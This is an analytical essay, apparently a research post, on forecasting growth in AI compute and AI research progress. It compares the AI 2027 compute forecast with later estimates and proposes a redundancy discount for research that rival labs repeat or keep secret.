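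Once the labs have most of the chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, spending on new chips would have to grow about threefold a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI investment could be $1 trillion in 2027. Tripling every year would bring it to $9 trillion by 2029, which seems possible only if AI had already transformed the economy. But Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to hold back the frontier labs in the near future.

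### How the AI 2027 forecast compares with what happened

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its estimates of computing power came from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which also divided growth into parts. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, so the world's compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. The leading lab's share would grow 1.5-fold a year as the industry became more concentrated, so that lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean assumed for illustration that the leading lab would be OpenAI.

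| | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.7 million |
| World's stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| World's growth in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading lab, average over 2025 | 1 million | About 900,000 |
| Growth of leading lab | 3.4-fold a year | 4.5-fold in 2025 |

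The average of 900,000 assumes that OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate through the year.

Dean's totals for 2025 were close, partly because Dean started with too many chips but underestimated how fast their number would grow, and the two errors offset each other. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's total compute tripled in 2025 and the lab's share of it grew 1.5 times, so the lab's own compute grew 4.5 times. By these estimates, Dean was right about the growth in the lab's share and too low on the growth in the world's total. This is only one year, and if the estimates from OpenAI's cloud bills are right, OpenAI's share hardly grew.

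If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach about 135 million H100-equivalents, a third more than the 100 million Dean predicted. Dean's spending forecasts were also close or too low. Dean predicted that the leading lab would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

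The forecast is less convincing about how a lab divides its compute. Dean, who called this part exploratory, assumed that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and research experiments took 4%. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about 7% that year. Dean's category may be broader, since it doesn't separate runs that led to a released model from those that failed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

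The choice greatly affects the predicted size of a run. For a model that would train from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean multiplied 18 million chips by the lab's 9% share, then by the 40% of the lab's chips used for the run, which gives about 650,000 H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30% utilization, eight months of training takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If the run used 7% of the lab's chips instead of 40%, the total would be 7 × 10²⁶, much closer to the estimate for Grok 4. Dean could therefore be nearly right about the number of chips and still overestimate the largest run by several times.

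### Reading an industry total as one project's budget

The most common mistake is to treat the whole industry's compute as if one project could use it all. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 had worked on the same model for 100 days at 30% utilization, the run would have used about 10²⁹ operations, 200 times as many as Grok 4's training run. Even if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will take more than three years to grow 200-fold, so someone who made this mistake would expect a run of that size years too early.

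OpenAI's whole computing fleet could have performed about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time. But OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for more than three months.

Industry totals are useful when someone could combine the chips. Berg and Ho added up the chips American companies were likely to have because they wanted to know what a government could do if it took control of them. The same total would be a poor guide to what OpenAI would do next.

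People can also count the same chips twice. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the 38% that the five frontier labs used would give 109%, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from these companies. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it, so its 300,000 H100-equivalents count toward SpaceX's total for ownership and Anthropic's for use.

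Forecasters can also go wrong by changing which compute they count partway through a forecast. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and its compute grew 17-fold in the next two years. A forecaster who compared OpenAI's compute in 2023 with that of all five labs in 2025 would find 59-fold growth, most of it from adding four companies.

The mistake is harder to notice with research compute because discoveries from different labs partly add up. But a forecast that treats the five labs' 3.1 million H100-equivalents as one research budget assumes that secretive rivals can share results and avoid repeating experiments as well as a single project could.

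## How to discount total compute for repeated work

A forecaster could reduce the industry's total compute by some fraction, called a redundancy discount, to account for research that labs repeat or keep to themselves. With a discount of 60%, only 40% of the labs' combined compute would count. The best-known models of AI progress don't apply such a discount. Some cover a single lab and leave out its rivals, while others treat the whole world as one lab.

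### Models of a single lab

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate AI research by simulating one "AGI project". AI first takes over the AGI project's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. It then gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called "research taste". The AGI project's own supply of compute limits how many experiments it can run.

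The model's overview does not list help from rivals as an input, but the forecast includes some of it indirectly. The forecast starts from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI models can complete, and those measurements cover models from several companies that were learning from each other. In effect, the forecast assumes that a lab will keep getting about as much help from rivals as before.

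Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also simulates one developer, starting from the point at which AI can do all its research. Software then improves at this rate:

improvement per year = a × (L^α × C^(1–α))^λ × S^(1–β)

S is the level of software, L is research labor, C is compute for experiments and a is a constant. Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, which gives labor and compute equal weight, and 0.25 for β, which makes improvements gradually harder to find. The parallelization exponent, λ, is 0.6 and covers researchers getting in each other's way inside the developer. The equation has no term for rivals.

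In a related calculation, Forethought applies this penalty to extra researchers but not to faster ones. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Having the same number of researchers think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, each lab has its own algorithms, which improve only through its own staff and research compute. If OpenAI picked up a method from a DeepMind paper, the model would attribute the improvement to OpenAI's own staff and compute. The model allows for a λ below 1, but Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate λ. The missing spillovers don't directly affect their main estimate of how easily labs can replace compute with researchers, because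 that estimate requires only how much of each the labs used and what it cost.

### Models of the whole world

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts from world totals. In this model, the size of the largest training run is the world's AI compute multiplied by the fraction used for that run. Labor and compute from the whole world improve a single stock of software, and the largest run uses the latest version, so whichever lab does the run has everyone's discoveries immediately. The model includes a "stepping on toes" penalty for researchers working in parallel, but no delay or loss from secrecy.

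Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, assumes that a single benevolent planner decides how much the world invests in chips, software research and everything else. Epoch AI chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. But a planner has no rivals, so it never pays to repeat a discovery that another lab is keeping secret.

GATE has an option that makes the planner undervalue the benefits of research to others. The planner then invests too little, as companies might if their discoveries leaked to competitors. The option changes total spending on research, but not how much of it labs repeat.

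### Models that mix labs with the field

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Their most relevant estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI measured research effort by counting everyone who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson used such estimates to judge what would happen if AI systems took over AI research.

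In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combined an estimate of algorithmic progress across the whole field with staff figures from individual labs, and they measured compute by the growth of the world's AI chips. They note that a reader can interpret their model as describing either the economy or a single AI company.

| Model | Whose research it counts | Repeated work | Help from rivals |
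|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | One project | No separate term for rivals | Only through past trends |
| Forethought | One developer | λ of 0.6 inside the developer | No separate term |
| Whitfill and Wu | Each of four labs | λ of 1 or less, not estimated | None |
| Davidson | The world | Penalty for parallel work | Complete and immediate |
| Epoch AI's GATE | The world, under one planner | No rivals to repeat work | Complete, with an option to underinvest |
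| Eth and Davidson | A field, then automated research | Left out of the main projection | Part of the field's past progress |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Labs and the world | Part of the measured return to research | Part of the field's past progress |

### A formula for the rivals' useful work

Real labs are somewhere between total isolation and complete sharing. This formula is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the models above:

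useful input = leader's compute + u × s × rivals' compute

Here, the factor u is the share of the rivals' work that produces findings the leader wouldn't otherwise have, and s is the share of that work that reaches the leader in time to be useful.

A forecaster should first remove the compute that serves users. If all five labs use the same share of their compute for research, removing it doesn't change each lab's percentage of the total, so the forecaster can use the total compute figures for the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.743 million H100-equivalents, and its four rivals together had 4.384 million.

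If u is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the rivals' work is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 4.384 million, or about 0.66 million H100-equivalents, to OpenAI. Adding OpenAI's own compute gives 2.40 million, which is 39% of the five labs' total, so the redundancy discount is 61%.

The last column of this table is useful input divided by the leader's own compute, with the result raised to the power of λ = 0.5.

| u | s | Useful share of the total | Redundancy discount | Speed compared with the leader alone |
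|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 28% | 72% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 39% | 61% | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.87 |

The rivals have 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, but at the lower pair of values they speed up its research by only 17%. This comparison leaves out any extra effort OpenAI makes because it has rivals.

The assumption that all labs use the same share of their compute for research is probably wrong, though it may not matter much. Raising Anthropic's research share from 50% to 60%, as its 2025 spending implies, lowers the useful share from 39% to 38%. But if all four rivals used only a quarter of their compute for research while OpenAI used half, the useful share would be 53%. A forecaster can't rule this out without knowing the other labs' research shares.

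### Choosing values for u and s

Nobody has measured u or s, and it is easy to set u too high by comparing the leader with one rival at a time. Suppose there are 100 improvements to find, and each of the five labs finds 40 of them at random. Any one rival would find about 24 that the leader missed, so 60% of its work would be new. But the four rivals also repeat each other's work. Their 160 discoveries would include only about 52 different improvements that the leader lacks, so u for the whole group is 52 ÷ 160, or about 0.33.

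The value of s depends on how many findings spread, how long they take and how soon they go out of date. If 80% of new findings eventually reach the leader, after an average of 4.5 months, and each would have been useful for a year, then

s = 0.8 × (12 – 4.5) ÷ 12 = 0.5

Multiplying the two averages could still overstate the benefit. Labs have the most reason to hide findings their rivals are unlikely to make, so the newest work may spread the least. The leader might also have to retest rivals' findings on its own models. If the tests took a tenth of the compute that produced them, the 39% would fall to 38%.

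Skills copied through distillation shouldn't count toward s, because the lab that copies them doesn't learn the findings that produced them. A forecaster who counted them would overestimate the leader's next model.

When a forecast covers everything the industry discovers, whichever lab knows it, s should stay at 1 because secret discoveries still count. The useful share of total compute then rises to 50% when u is 0.3 and to 79% when u is 0.7.

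### Why a constant discount cancels out of growth

A forecaster who extends a trend may not need a discount at all. Suppose the labs' research compute triples in a year and 39% of it is useful both before and after. Useful input also triples:

(0.39 × 3 × compute) ÷ (0.39 × compute) = 3

Any other constant percentage would give the same answer, because the discount affects a growth rate only if it changes over time. The discount does matter when a forecaster compares amounts of compute at one time, for example to estimate how much a merger would help.

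This applies to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They wanted to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding staff and compute. One part of the answer is the return to research, which they estimate as

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

They put both at about threefold a year, so the return is ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1. They also estimate that a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

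The actual increase seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive after models had gained about 16 ECI points. That works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was too high. A constant redundancy discount wouldn't change the 15% threshold.

A discount that grew over the period would raise the estimated return to research. Suppose research effort tripled each year, but labs became so secretive that useful effort grew only 2.5-fold a year. The same progress would then have come from less growth in useful effort, so the return would be ln(3) ÷ ln(2.5), or 1.2. The threshold would fall to 13%, still above 9%.

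Even a large change in the discount has a limited effect on the timing of a forecast. If useful input triples every year, moving from a useful share of 28% to one of 69% is worth

12 × log(69 ÷ 28) ÷ log(3) ≈ 10 months of growth

and it happens only once. Other modeling choices can matter more. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the full automation of coding back by three to five years, mainly because it had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to research.

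### How a forecaster can count duplication twice

Suppose 100 researchers in a field make 10 discoveries a year. The field grows to 400 researchers, who make only 20 different discoveries a year because half their work repeats what others are doing. Four times the effort produced twice the discoveries, so λ is 0.5.

A forecaster who knew about the repetition might cut the 400 researchers to 200 and then apply the λ of 0.5. This would predict 10 × √2, or about 14 discoveries, instead of the 20 that the field made, because the λ of 0.5 already includes the discount for repeated work. The forecaster should use either 400 researchers with a λ of 0.5 or 200 useful researchers with a λ of 1.

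The same problem can arise when the level of duplication is constant. Most models include a constant that sets the overall pace, such as *a* in Forethought's formula. If a forecaster chooses that constant to match the present rate of progress, it already reflects how much work labs repeat now.

In the table of speeds above, λ must therefore describe crowding inside the leading lab. If its value of 0.5 came from data on the whole field, it would already account for repetition between labs, and the 17% gain would be too low.

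Double counting can reverse a forecast. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(β – λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values, this factor is 2^(–0.05), or 0.97, so progress accelerates. If a forecaster lowered λ from 0.6 to 0.4 to allow for duplication between labs and changed nothing else, the factor would be 1.04 and progress would slow down.

Forethought avoids this by estimating the ratio λα ÷ β from past research effort and progress. A lower λ then requires a lower β, because the model must still fit the past data. If λ is 0.4 and the ratio stays at Forethought's median of 1.2, the factor is 0.98 and progress still accelerates, though more gradually.

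Eth and Davidson leave "stepping on toes" out of their main projection and say that including it would bring both fast and slow scenarios closer to steady exponential growth. They expect the effect to be smaller for AI researchers than for human researchers.

### When only one lab automates its research

Field data can also mislead a forecaster who applies it to one company. In the past, research effort grew at many labs at once, and each could learn from the others' growing research. If one company automates its research before its rivals do, only its own part of the useful input grows quickly.

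Suppose the leader's research input rises tenfold while its rivals' stays the same. The table uses the same illustrative formula and a λ of 0.5.

| u | s | Increase in useful input | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold |

A lab that learns a lot from its rivals starts out faster, so automating its own research gives it a smaller proportional boost. Forecasts that attribute all of a lab's past progress to its own staff and chips would overestimate that boost.

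Because Cunningham and colleagues' calculation mixes lab and field data, its result depends on which lab is used. Their figure for compute, about threefold growth a year, happens to match the growth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025. But Anthropic's total compute grew 5.7-fold that year. If its research compute grew as fast, its staff tripled, and it spent equally on compute and staff, its research effort grew about fourfold. Using that figure with the field's progress would lower the return to research to 0.77 and raise the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% to 20%.

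### More secrecy, faster copying and fewer labs

If the leader has a fraction f of the five labs' research compute, the useful share of the total is

f + u × s × (1 – f)

The table starts with u at 0.3 and s at 0.5, then changes one or two values. The last column shows how much the leader's useful input would grow if the change happened during a year when total compute tripled.

| Change | f | u | s | Useful share | Growth in useful input |
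|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 39% | 3.0-fold |
| More secrecy | 28% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% | 2.5-fold |
| Faster copying | 28% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 43% | 3.3-fold |
| Faster copying, more similar research | 28% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 38% | 2.9-fold |
| Leader outgrows its rivals | 40% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 49% | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind merge | 54% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 61% | 4.7-fold |

Secrecy could do more damage than the table shows. Labs that know less about each other's work may repeat more of it, which would lower u as well as s.

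Faster copying can help less than it seems, because it can also make the labs' later research more alike. In the table, a fall in u from 0.3 to 0.2 is enough to cancel that gain.

Concentration has the largest effect, because the leader can use all of its own findings. Computing power seems to be concentrating. OpenAI has forecast internally that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, before counting gains in chips' energy efficiency.

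But Anthropic is growing quickly too, and two large labs wouldn't pool their findings even if the others were small. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 45% of the five labs' compute, the useful share for either would be 53%, compared with 92% if one company owned both.

The merger figures assume that the combined company can use all its chips and research as well as one lab can. They also leave out the merger's effect on the variety of its research, which could make the real gain smaller.

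### One lab's large experiments or the whole field's

A forecaster also has to decide whose experiments to count. Labs may need to run experiments close to the size of their best models, and as those models grow, the same amount of compute is enough for fewer such experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tested this by estimating σ, the percentage by which labs increase their research compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A high σ means labs can easily use one in place of the other. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58. They then measured it as a number of near-frontier experiments:

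experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here, x is how many times smaller an experiment can be and still be good enough, so x is 1,000 if a thousandth of the size will do. With this measure, σ was –0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers couldn't make up for a shortage of experiments.

The two results point in opposite directions, and the evidence for each is weak. Both rely on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate for such experiments could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI's other research used about nine times as much compute as its final training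 runs in 2024.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, while the world's AI compute has recently grown about threefold. If both rates continued, the world could run 40% fewer frontier-sized experiments each year. Yet algorithmic progress has been fairly steady, which is hard to explain if such experiments are its main bottleneck.

The objection is weaker if each lab's own experiments are what matter. For example, a lab might spend $1 million on training a model and $500,000 on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. If it later spends $100 million on a model, each experiment at that relative size will cost $100,000 instead of $1,000. The lab can still run 500 of them for $50 million because its budget has grown as fast as its models, even if the world's supply of chips has not.

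The more useful count depends on how much the labs learn from each other. If every lab split its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, OpenAI's experiments would use as much compute as about nine of its final runs. Adding the rivals' useful work raises the total to 13 runs when u is 0.3 and s is 0.5, and to 23 when u is 0.7 and s is 0.8. If OpenAI could use every rival's results, the total would be 33.

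A lab could therefore run as many large experiments each year as before and still learn from fewer in total, because fewer rivals can afford to run them or because the remaining rivals share less. Counting only the lab's own experiments would miss that decline, while counting the whole field's would include results the lab never sees.
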